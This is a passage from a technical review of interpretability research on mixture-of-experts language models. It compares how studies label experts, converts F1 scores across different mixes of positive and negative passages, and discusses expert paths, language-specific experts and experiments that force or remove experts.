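| Procedure of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of 100 tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |

To check the scorer, two people judged 150 passages from 25 experts. They agreed with each other on 81% of the passages, and the scorer agreed with them on 86%. The scores are therefore not just a quirk of one language model, though the sample was small.

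Putting the autoencoder's features into words loses much of their information. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier given the features themselves predicted the router's choices with an F1 score of 0.73, while the written descriptions scored about 0.46. The classifier judges single tokens and the scorer for the descriptions judges passages, but both tests have a low share of positive cases.

### Why the scores differ

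F1 scores of 0.8 and 0.5 seem to describe very different levels of success. But suppose the scorer ignores the description and always answers "active". It finds every positive passage, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share p of positive passages in the test. Its score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This guesser would score 0.67 in the test by Herbst and colleagues, where half of the passages were positive, and 0.26 in the test by Lasy and colleagues, where 15% were. As Lasy and colleagues point out, the absolute scores of the two studies are not comparable.

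Recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative passages that the scorer wrongly accepts, don't depend on the mix of positive and negative passages, so we can use them to convert a score from one mix to another. RouterInterp's descriptions of gpt-oss-20b had an average recall of 64% and an average precision of 47%. If 150 of 1,000 passages are positive, that means 96 hits and about 108 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is then 108 out of 850, or 13%. With 500 positive and 500 negative passages, the same rates would give 320 hits, 64 false alarms and 180 misses, for an F1 score of 0.72.

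The table repeats this calculation for two simpler kinds of description that Lasy and colleagues tested. One comes from whole passages in which the router scored the expert highly, without using features. The other comes from a list of frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens.

| Descriptions based on | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1, 15% positive | F1, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (RouterInterp) | 64% | 13% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
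| Whole passages | 81% | 33% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of tokens | 59% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Nothing (always "active") | 100% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.67 |

The figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over many experts. For the same reason, the values in the 15% column are somewhat higher than the published averages, which are 0.50 for RouterInterp and 0.42 for each of the other two.

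Changing the mix of positives and negatives in the test reverses the order of the top two methods. Descriptions based on whole passages are broad, so they find more of the positives but also produce more false alarms. A balanced test has few negatives, so these false alarms lower the score only slightly. RouterInterp has a small lead over this simpler method on the difference between recall and false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on the mix, with 51 percentage points against 48.

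The conversion also works in the other direction. A label with 80% precision and recall on a balanced test has a false-alarm rate of 20%. If only 15% of passages were positive, its F1 score would fall from 0.80 to 0.55 with the same label and scorer. That is close to RouterInterp's score, so the mix of passages alone could account for most of the gap between the published scores.

The choice of passages helps explain why the procedure of Herbst and colleagues scored only 0.31 to 0.38 when Lasy and colleagues applied it. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their labels on the 40 strongest passages for each expert, whereas Lasy and colleagues tested on any passage with a token that the router had sent to the expert. Suppose all of an expert's strongest passages contain LaTeX, but LaTeX makes up only 2% of the tokens the expert processes. The label "LaTeX" would score 1.0 on the strongest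 passages. On ordinary passages it would match only 2% of the positives, so its F1 score would be 0.04 even with no false positives. Something like this seems to have happened in OLMoE-1B-7B, where 19% of the labels from this procedure were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

The scorers also followed different instructions. Herbst and colleagues' scorer could accept a rough fit, while Lasy and colleagues' scorer had to reject a match based only on a shared word or topic.

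Each explainer's instructions were also biased towards its designers' preferred hypothesis. Herbst and colleagues told their explainer to find the common thread and give a single hypothesis, so even an expert with four unrelated roles would get one phrase. Lasy and colleagues gave theirs passages from 45 features and let the description be as long as necessary. They told it to merge similar patterns, but evidence presented in 45 groups is still likely to produce a list.

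Once we allow for these differences, the two studies are compatible. There is good evidence both that an expert's largest contributions tend to share a describable pattern, from Herbst and colleagues, and that a single such pattern does not cover all the tokens an expert receives, from Lasy and colleagues. The second result matters more for reading the router's choice as a sign of something in the text, because most selections are ordinary. Even with RouterInterp's longer descriptions, the scorer missed about a third of them.

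Lasy and colleagues make a related point about experts that other researchers have linked to a language or task. An expert can run on most Spanish text even if Spanish is only a small part of what it processes, so seeing it run would be poor evidence that the text is Spanish.

### Labels based on what an expert adds

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, label experts by their output. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is the weighted sum of the outputs of eight experts. The autoencoder multiplies this sum by a fixed vector vᵢ for each feature i and adds a constant bᵢ. The activation of an active feature therefore splits exactly into one part per expert:

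fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (vᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

where uⱼ is the output of expert j and gⱼ is its routing weight. If three experts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a feature, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10% (Zhuo and colleagues leave out negative contributions). They call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share, adjusted so that the shares of all 128 experts add up to one, is at least 20%. In layer 30, 85% of about a million features had one or two dominant experts.

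A language model then described up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominates. For expert 50, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% in a random sample from the other experts. The descriptions for three other experts mostly concerned web pages (78.6% against 3.5%), geometry (78.1% against 2.0%), and arithmetic and polynomials (59.1% against 6.7%). These results are easier to interpret than an F1 score alone because each figure comes with its base rate.

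In the full list of 128 labels, at least a dozen join themes with no obvious connection. Expert 72's label is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", expert 111's combines competitive programming with Star Wars, and expert 3's combines Christian theology with role-playing games. Many experts have a coherent theme at their output, but superposed specialisation also occurs there.

The percentages also count features, not tokens. If expert 50 dominates a thousand rare features about Java and one very common feature about commas, the share for Java is over 99%, although most of the tokens the expert processes may involve commas. Zhuo and colleagues do not test whether someone who knows the label "Java" could predict when the router selects expert 50. Their autoencoder leaves a quarter of the variation in that layer's output unexplained.

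The choice of model may also matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so each expert has to cover fewer micro-domains. Herbst and colleagues got their highest label scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two views by looking at neurons. In six models, they scored every neuron by the size of its contribution, including the routing weight, on text from areas such as medicine, mathematics and code. They kept the top 6.25% for each area. Two samples from the same area shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different areas.

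The neurons that were important for just one domain were concentrated in certain experts. For a typical domain, the 13% to 23% of experts with an unusually large share of its neurons held 66% to 83% of those neurons. These experts also contained neurons for other domains. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an expert can serve several domains and still receive more text from the domains whose neurons it holds. This would explain why some researchers find domain preferences while others find no clear boundaries between experts.

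Part of that link comes from the importance score, which includes the routing weight, so an expert that runs often on medical text will tend to have important medical neurons. The correlation between an expert's share of an area's neurons and its preference for that area's text was between 0.37 and 0.67 in the six models. Correcting the scores for how often each expert runs lowered it to between 0.16 and 0.38. The format of the text also affects which neurons score highest. Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and written answers shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, so some "medical" neurons may reflect the type of exercise rather than the subject.

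### A test for both hypotheses

OLMoE-1B-7B would be a convenient model for a shared test, because Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. have both labelled its experts. The researchers would choose the layers and held-out passages in advance and use one scorer with one set of instructions. They would report recall and false-alarm rate separately, so that nobody would have to convert scores between different mixes of passages.

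They would also sort the positive passages into tenths by the size of the expert's contribution and score each tenth separately. If an expert has one narrow task, its short label should stay accurate well beyond the strongest tenth. If it has many unrelated roles, the label's recall should fall quickly while its false-alarm rate stays low.

The explainer should also vary the length of its descriptions, for example by writing one phrase, then two, then five for each expert. For an expert with one task, the second phrase should add little to the score. Lasy and colleagues have already measured part of this relationship. Their scores rose steeply with the first few features and then more slowly, gaining only about 0.03 between 25 and 45 features while the descriptions grew by about 90 tokens. This suggests that each expert has several roles, but the extra features may only have sharpened the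 description of a single role. Distinguishing these possibilities would require judging whether the added phrases name new topics or refine the first one.

Two controls would show how much of a score is specific to the expert. Scoring each expert with a label written for another expert in the same layer would reveal labels that fit almost anything. Labelling a random router's choices would show how much of the score comes from the hidden states alone.

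## Reading paths and smaller experts instead of single experts

If the label for one expert has to cover both injuries and electronic components, a single expert may be the wrong unit to label. A researcher could instead label the combination of routing choices across several layers, or build a model whose experts are small enough to have one function each.

Combining expert choices from several layers can narrow down a token's subject by elimination. Suppose expert 17 in one layer runs on legal text and recipes, and expert 5 in the next layer runs on recipes and chess. Neither expert alone identifies the subject, but a token that passes through both probably comes from a recipe. An expert path is the sequence of experts that a token passes through. Researchers usually record only the top-scoring expert in each layer. Even then, with 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are 32⁹ possible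 paths, or about 35 trillion.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) argues that a path responds to one concept even though a single expert responds to several. The paper takes the claim about single experts from earlier studies and offers new evidence about paths.

### Splitting the hidden state

They first split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not. The scores for a hidden state h are Rh, where R is the matrix whose rows are one layer's expert vectors.

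1. A singular value decomposition writes R as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the hidden state, and Σ lists how strongly R responds to each.
2. Projecting h onto the directions with a non-zero response gives the router-visible part, h_vis = VVᵀh.
3. The remainder, h_blind = h − h_vis, is the router-blind part. It adds nothing to any score, because R · h_blind = 0.

For example, if two experts have vectors (3, 3) and (−1, −1), the hidden state (5, 1) gives them scores of 18 and −6. The router responds only to the diagonal direction, so the hidden state's visible part is (3, 3), which gives the same two scores, and its blind part is (2, −2), which gives zero for both.

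In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part covers at most 32 of 2,880 directions. The split needs no training and is exact, but only for one layer. The selected experts process both parts, so information in the blind part at one layer can affect the router in the next.

Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". They trained probes on each part to predict the top-scoring expert, using about 2 million tokens of web text in six models.

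| Part of the hidden state | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65% to 75% |

The 99% is expected, since a linear probe can learn the router's own weights. Ye and colleagues say that the visible part contains almost no information about the next layer's choice, but 35% is far above the 1% to 3% expected from guessing if all the experts in a layer received equal shares. The blind part also gives a probe many more numbers to work with (2,848 against 32 in gpt-oss-20b), so a probe on 32 random directions from the blind part would be a fairer comparison. The same objection applies to their finding that a token's language, identity and position are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers.

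The visible part also changes a lot between neighbouring layers, while the blind part stays similar. Ye and colleagues conclude that the control signal "rotates", so that each layer sorts tokens differently. But each layer has its own router, and if two routers respond to different directions, the visible part will change between them even if the hidden state stays the same. The rotation therefore mainly reflects differences between the routers. It still supports reading paths, because a second routing choice adds little if it repeats the first.

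The amount of repetition seems to differ between models. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model with 16 experts in each of 24 layers. They renumbered the experts so that those in neighbouring layers matched as well as possible. On average, 62% of tokens then went to experts with the same number in two consecutive layers, compared with about 6% if the choices were unrelated and evenly spread.

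### One colon, several paths

Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths that the colon token took through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths differ visibly depending on whether the colon introduces a data type in code, a list in ordinary prose or the minutes in a clock time. The token is the same every time, so the path depends on more than which token is being processed.

However, the three uses come from different kinds of text, so the paths may reflect the kind of text, such as code, rather than the colon's function. A researcher could test this by comparing colons within the same Python file, where a colon can also come before an indented block or appear in a clock time in a comment. Ternovtsii and Bilak found sensitivity to context by comparing which experts the word "bank" activates in different contexts, so this sensitivity is not unique to paths.

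For their main result, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that followed the same path from layer 8 to layer 16. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, 海外 and 境外. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. A third contains brand names, including Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo. Ye and colleagues describe these as typical of thousands of groups but do not count how many groups include more than one language.

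They then tested whether the visible part is the source of this structure. In each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters, once by the visible part, once by the blind part and once by the whole hidden state. Tokens formed a group if they fell in the same cluster in every layer. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, used an automated screen to remove any that made no sense, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining group. Groups averaged 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole state.

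At least 95% of the groups passed the screen in all three cases, yet Ye and colleagues describe the groups from the visible part as more monosemantic. But ten uses of the same word in similar contexts can also share a single meaning, so the result shows that the visible part groups tokens more abstractly, not that its groups are easier to interpret. Some of the extra variety may come from discarding most of the hidden state. Clustering on 32 random directions would measure how much of it does.

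### Small groups are easier to name

Given enough data, a path predicts any concept at least as well as any single expert along it, because the predictor can ignore the other layers. The useful comparison is between a path and other equally detailed descriptions of a token.

Nine choices among 32 experts carry up to 45 bits of information. Only about 23 bits are needed to give each of 10 million tokens its own number, so in principle every token could have its own path. If the tokens were split evenly by top expert, each expert would have 312,500 of them. It is much easier to find a common theme in ten tokens than in 312,500, whatever rule selected the ten.

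Ye and colleagues do not compare paths with single experts on groups of equal size. A researcher could do this by taking ten tokens that share a path and ten tokens from one expert with hidden states that are close together, then asking people to judge the coherence of each group without knowing which is which. If the second group were just as coherent, the hidden states and small group size would explain the coherence, and the path would add nothing.

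Random routers, a useful control for single experts, would serve for paths too, since some random paths would probably look meaningful.

A path that records only the top-scoring expert in each layer also leaves out much of the routing. Gpt-oss-20b runs four of 32 experts on each token in each layer, and there are 35,960 ways to choose those four. Two tokens on the same path can therefore differ in three of their four experts in every layer.

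Gu and colleagues found linguistic patterns in paths through all 24 layers of their models. Some paths mostly process punctuation, while others process people's names, verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. Their evidence is a set of word clouds for selected paths. Researchers have found similar categories in single experts.

In their sample of 7.18 million tokens, a model with ordinary routing used 6.26 million different paths. At least 74% of the tokens therefore had a path to themselves, which is the share if every shared path had exactly two tokens. Nobody can name most of these paths by looking for what their tokens have in common, because each has only one.

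Gu and colleagues say that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths. This was inevitable, because 7 million tokens can use at most 7 million paths. The repeated paths are better evidence of structure, since independent, uniform routing choices would almost never produce the same path twice. Some repeats may come from phrases that are common in the sample.

Gu and colleagues also built PathMoE, in which each block of four consecutive layers shares one set of router weights. Neighbouring layers then chose the same expert number for 85.6% of tokens, and the number of different paths fell to 5.11 million. The model improved, with perplexity falling from 12.91 to 12.29 and accuracy on eight language tasks rising from 47.5% to 49.6%. If each layer's choice were valuable mainly because it sorts tokens in a new way, making neighbouring layers repeat each other's choices should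 have made the model worse. Restricting such a model to 500 common paths had little effect on accuracy, so many of the differences between paths may matter little to performance.

Their comparison also includes frozen random routers, which did much worse than learned ones, with a perplexity of 16.14. Fan and colleagues and Mohamud and colleagues found that frozen and learned routers nearly tied, but that result may not hold for every design.

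### Language-specific experts, layer by layer

Comparing the results layer by layer resolves much of the apparent conflict between reports of experts for particular languages and reports of groups that combine English, Chinese and Spanish.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translations of the same sentences through four models. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens and measured how much this average differed from the English version's. The difference was large in the first and last layers and small in the middle. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B and also clear in gpt-oss-20b, the model in which Ye and colleagues grouped paths. In OLMoE, which its developers trained mainly on English, the pattern appeared only for languages the model can partly process, such as French and Chinese.

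Ye and colleagues took their groups from layers 8 to 16 of 24 because their probes found the least information about language in the visible part at those layers. The probes found more in the earliest and last layers. All these results fit together if the outer layers route partly by language and the middle layers do so much less. A path through all 24 layers would include the outer ones, so probably far fewer groups would cross languages. Whether paths are independent of language therefore depends on which layers the researcher includes.

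Subject matter shows the opposite pattern. Bandarkar and colleagues compared medical and mathematical text with general text and found that routing differed most in the middle layers, though the effect was weaker than for languages. This supports the idea that routing in those layers depends more on meaning.

Routing in the middle layers still depends partly on language. Related languages such as Bengali and Assamese had more similar routing there than unrelated ones. Routing for Bambara, a West African language that the models barely understand, was very different from routing for English at every depth. The models had better reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between routing distance from English and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Groups built from English,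 Chinese and Spanish cannot show whether paths also combine languages that a model handles badly.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that mostly serve one language in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded how often each expert ran on each language and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language's share of the total exceeded a threshold. Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle layers. English and Chinese had the most, the low-resource languages Bengali and Swahili also had many, and languages such as German and Spanish had very few.

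To test whether the model relied on these experts, Chen and colleagues blocked the router from selecting the experts for one language at a time and gave the model school mathematics problems in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers with experts removed | Bengali | Swahili | German | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 54.8 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
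| Early | 53.6 | 6.8 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| Middle | 84.0 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Late | 72.4 | 20.4 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 94.4 |

Removing the experts of other languages usually had little effect, so the damage is specific to the language. The small effect in the middle layers is less informative, because those layers had fewer exclusive experts to remove. But the number of experts doesn't explain everything, since English had many exclusive experts and removing them did little damage in any part of the model, perhaps because other experts can also process English.

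For Bengali and Swahili, then, a single expert in an early or late layer can be a reasonable sign of the language. But "exclusive" means exclusive among the ten languages in the analysis. An expert exclusive to Bengali might be responding to its script, and testing it on Assamese, which uses nearly the same script, would help show whether it is.

### Fewer concepts in each expert

If experts have several jobs because there are too few of them, adding more should help. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using toy models where the features are known. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. An expert compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, then rebuilds x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If the expert represents more features than h has numbers, the features are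 in superposition and can interfere with one another.

The researchers gave every model 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. One model was an ordinary network, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a model had, the fewer features it represented per dimension. Features in different experts cannot interfere, so the router helps keep them apart. But the ordinary network rebuilt its inputs most accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

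Chaudhari and colleagues call this greater monosemanticity, by which they mean less interference between features, not one feature per expert. They also trained 100 models with ten experts each and looked for features that an expert represented with little interference. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no such feature and 387 had exactly one.

Even when an expert has one clean feature, whether it runs can be a poor sign of whether that feature is present. On average, the 387 experts ran on 9.6% of all inputs and on 17.9% of inputs that contained their feature among others. When their feature was the only one present, they ran 67% of the time. Setting the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own features raised that rate to 100%, but on inputs with many features, as real text nearly always has, the rate only reached 23.9%.

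Chaudhari and colleagues show that a mixture of experts can avoid interference entirely if every combination of active features has its own expert. With 100 features and ten active at a time, that would take about 17 trillion experts. The features in their toy models are statistically independent, so these models cannot show whether related topics tend to share an expert, which is where the domain and superposed specialisation hypotheses differ.

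Larger models show signs of the same trend. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Zhuo and colleagues studied layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts, and found that only 20 of the 8,128 pairs of experts had features that overlapped by more than 5%. But an expert that shares few features with others can still combine unrelated topics, as with the expert for Christian theology and role-playing games.

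*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) compares image models with 32 and 256 experts. In randomly chosen examples, experts in the larger set seem to specialise more in single visual themes. But with eight times as many experts, each handles an eighth as many images on average, so its images would look more alike even if the experts divided the data only by rough similarity. Paths have the same problem with group size.

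### A quarter of a million experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so one version of their model stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and can join any first half to any second half. Leaving out the constants, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Selecting an expert therefore takes two choices among 512, so each expert is itself a short path, and it shares each of its halves with 511 others. A second version, which generally performed better, splits the experts in another way.

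Park and colleagues identify experts for chemical compounds, US states and cartilage, among others. They report that "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and another in "Bayesian". Some of the labels fit their published examples only loosely. For the expert labelled "Bay Areas", seven of the ten strongest tokens are "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so "regional bodies" might be a better label. The strongest tokens for "chemical compounds" include the F in "Formula F2", a product name. The strongest examples are also little guide to an expert's ordinary activity, as with the labels of Herbst and colleagues.

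Park and colleagues ran a broader test on 14 exam subjects, counting an expert as specialised if its routing probability for one subject was at least twice that for any other. On average, 2.2% of Monet's experts qualified for each subject, while none of OLMoE's did. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the experts for Python lowered success on Python tasks by 30.6 percentage points. Results for five other languages ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.9, with an average loss of 1.1.

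This design performs slightly worse than ordinary models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet scored 45.3%, 47.8% and 51.1% at three sizes, while ordinary models with slightly fewer parameters scored 46.3%, 48.4% and 52.0%. Monet also loses much of the usual saving in computation because, to run efficiently on current hardware, it computes all the halves for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero.

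### Routing to the quietest experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model that changes both the experts and the router. The experts use ReLU, which leaves most of their neurons at exactly zero. The router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate on a token and selects the experts with the fewest. The estimate uses only the mean and spread of each expert's weights, because running every expert to count its active neurons would lose the computation that routing saves.

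Chess provides a test with known answers because the moves of a game determine the position of every piece. Yang and colleagues trained small models on written game records and examined their neurons. The coverage score is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each fact about the board, averaged over a list of facts. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

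| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Standard mixture with the new router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Standard mixture with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all the improvement over a standard mixture comes from ReLU, and the new router adds about 0.01 to each score. The comparison with the ordinary network favours the mixtures, as it did with the probes of Herbst and colleagues, because a mixture has 16,384 neurons to search in the layer and the ordinary network has 4,096.

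Monet scored below the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot specialise independently because they share parts. This result does not directly contradict the findings of Park and colleagues, who studied which subjects activate an expert, whereas Yang and colleagues tested which neurons detect a chess position.

MoE-X predicted ordinary text worse than a standard mixture of experts at the small size, but better at the medium size. On one collection of web pages, the small version had a perplexity of 19.4, against 18.4 for the standard mixture, and the medium version had 14.8, against 15.4. In a balanced test of written labels, the small version's neurons scored about as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the medium version's neurons scored higher.

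All these scores describe neurons. The router is designed to select the experts it predicts will be least active, but finding out which concepts lead to that choice would require scoring the selections themselves against facts about the board.

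## Forcing, removing and replacing switches

Labels and paths describe when an expert runs. To find out what difference the expert makes, a researcher has to change the router's choice while keeping the text the same. Herbst and colleagues ranked experts by their contribution to a target word without removing any.

Suppose expert 17 runs on most legal text and someone has labelled it "law". Removing the expert tests whether the model needs it to predict legal text. Forcing it to run on a recipe tests whether expert 17 is enough to make legal words more likely. Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar when they inserted codes to send a simulated ant to a chosen square. Replacing expert 17 with expert 40, at the same place and with the same weight, tests whether it matters which expert runs.

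These tests can give different answers for the same expert. Forcing an expert to run may be enough to produce a behavior, even if removing it has no effect because another expert does the same job. Conversely, removing an expert that handles punctuation may hurt the model's predictions of legal text, but forcing that expert to run on a recipe would not make the model produce legal text.

There are also two ways to remove an expert. If a layer runs expert 17 with weight 0.6 and expert 5 with weight 0.4 on a token, the researcher can set expert 17's output to zero, which leaves 0.4 · E₅(x). Or the researcher can block the router from selecting expert 17, so that expert 9 takes its place. After rescaling, the layer might then output 0.7 · E₅(x) + 0.3 · E₉(x). Zeroing measures the effect of losing expert 17's contribution, while blocking measures how much worse the model does with a substitute.

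### What a control has to match

Forcing, removing or replacing a switch can produce hidden states unlike those in training, which may worsen predictions regardless of what the expert does. Researchers therefore compare the effect of changing the chosen expert's switch with the effect of changing another's, often one picked at random.

A randomly chosen expert is usually too weak a comparison. If a layer runs 8 of 128 experts on each token, an expert runs on about 6% of tokens on average. If expert 17 runs on 30% of legal tokens, removing it takes away almost five times as much computation as removing an average expert, so it could look five times as important even if every expert did the same thing. A fair comparison is an expert that runs about as often as expert 17 on the same text, has about the same routing weight and adds a vector of about the same length. In a forcing experiment, the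 routing weight matters most because it determines how much of the layer's output comes from the forced expert.

The model may depend on expert 17 because that expert runs on so much legal text. An unmatched comparison includes this dependence, but matching removes it and isolates the effect of what the expert adds each time it runs.

### Digits and religion

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens onto whole expert paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built on Ye and colleagues' finding that a colon takes different paths in code and in clock times. For each layer, they found the expert that most often ranked first for a few example tokens, then added 8 to its routing score while the model generated text. The router chose the other seven experts as usual.

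Athmaram and colleagues' first test used colons that introduce a data type in Python code. Normally, 8.7% of the characters the model wrote next were digits. Forcing the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39 raised the share to 79.2%, while forcing a path of random experts with the same bonus lowered it to 1.8%. The researchers report a 44-fold difference between the two paths, but the increase over the untouched model is about ninefold.

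That is still a large effect, and it shows that the choice of experts can change what the model writes. But the model did not write clock times. One continuation began 188108824081, which contains no recognisable hour or minute. "Digits come next" is therefore a more accurate description of this path than "clock time".

They then built a religion path from Chinese words and forced it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English and Chinese words share no tokens, so the path could not work by repeating the words it came from. English religion words were 7.1 times as likely as on a random path, with their total probability rising from 0.12% to 0.83%. For a second word list, the ratio was 12.4. In a related experiment, the untouched model gave religion words a probability of 0.29%, so the increase over normal behaviour may be closer to threefold.

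The text itself barely changed, which is unsurprising at such low probabilities. At 0.83% per token, a religion word would appear in about 15% of 20-token continuations if the model drew each word at random from its predictions, and in almost none if it always chose the most likely word.

Another reason, Athmaram and colleagues suggest, is that digits reinforce themselves and religion words do not. Forcing only the first token raised the share of digits from 8.5% to 21%, and forcing the first four raised it to 60%. This is good evidence that a run of digits tends to continue once it has started. It doesn't show that religion words lack this property, because the model rarely wrote one. Inserting one into the text and counting how many more follow would test that directly.

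Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly. Law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Even the effect on religion was less specific than the sevenfold rise suggests. Compared with forcing a random path, forcing the religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13, but forcing the nature path also multiplied them by about 5 and lowered the odds of nature words by a third. A rise in religion words is therefore weak evidence that the forced experts concern religion, unless it exceeds the rise from forcing other concepts' paths.

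The researchers could not explain why some concepts respond and others don't. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of its vocabulary predicted the strength of the effect (the correlation was 0.11 for both), but nine concepts are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship.

### How forcing changes an expert's weight

Adding a bonus to a routing score does more than get the expert selected. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weights of the eight selected experts add up to one, so the forced expert's weight is

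g = exp(s + 8) / [exp(s + 8) + Σ exp(sⱼ)]

where s is its original score and the sum covers the other seven. Suppose those seven all score 0 and the forced expert scores −3. With the bonus it scores 5, and its weight is 148 / (148 + 7) = 0.96. The other seven experts are left with 4% of the weight between them. Forcing one expert in this way is nearly the same as removing all the others.

In the experiments, the forced expert's weight was about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that ranks first naturally. The forced expert already ranked first in every layer with a bonus of 6, but raising the bonus to 8 more than tripled the probability of clock-time tokens, from 0.139 to 0.457. Since the top expert was the same, the additional effect must come from its weight.

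Athmaram and colleagues therefore set the weight directly. They aimed for 0.42, but rescaling brought the actual weight to 0.55. At that weight, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words on the first list to 3.45 times that of the untouched model, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 9.8. Random experts did not raise it at any weight. On the second list the estimate was 2.9, but the interval included 1, which means no effect. With a target of one-eighth, an equal share among eight experts, the effect on the first list disappeared.

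They also replaced the religion experts with others that run equally often or produce outputs of similar length. At full strength, the religion path raised religion words 3.7 times as much as the experts matched for frequency and 6.6 times as much as those matched for length. These are the study's most convincing results because they show that the identity of the experts matters as well as their weight. However, the router would seldom assign a weight this high.

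### Taking one expert away

Forcing cannot show whether the model relies on a religion expert when it processes religious text. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by removing one router-selected expert in a single layer and comparing the result with removing a matched expert. They used up to 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept. Removing the religion expert had no reliable selective effect, and neither did removing the clock-time expert.

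The clock-time test had little chance of detecting an effect, because the model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%. The religion test was more informative. Removing the religion expert made the expected answer at most about 10% less likely than removing a matched expert of similar output length, based on the 95% interval. A single expert in a single layer therefore makes little difference to these answers, though the whole path might make more.

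Engineers who shrink models often delete the experts that run least or have the weakest activations, assuming that these matter least. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption for four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average routing weight when it runs, the size of its activation, and how much its activation varies. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of three models (OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 tests.

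Each test used 200 token positions and went as follows.

1. Take the experts running at that position and rank them by the statistic.
2. Set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and record how much the loss rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the lowest-ranked one.
4. Check whether removing the highest-ranked expert does reliably more harm.

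None of the 60 tests met the researchers' standard, which required significance after correction for multiple tests and agreement from a second, rank-based test. All 60 effect sizes, calculated as the average difference in harm divided by the standard deviation of the differences, were below 0.23.

With 200 positions, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.14 either way, so the tests could easily miss small effects. For activation size, removing the higher-ranked expert did more harm on average in 14 of the 15 tests, with a mean effect of about 0.065. Detecting an effect that small four times out of five would take roughly 1,900 positions per test, even without the correction. The results are good evidence against a strong predictor, but they don't rule out a weak one.

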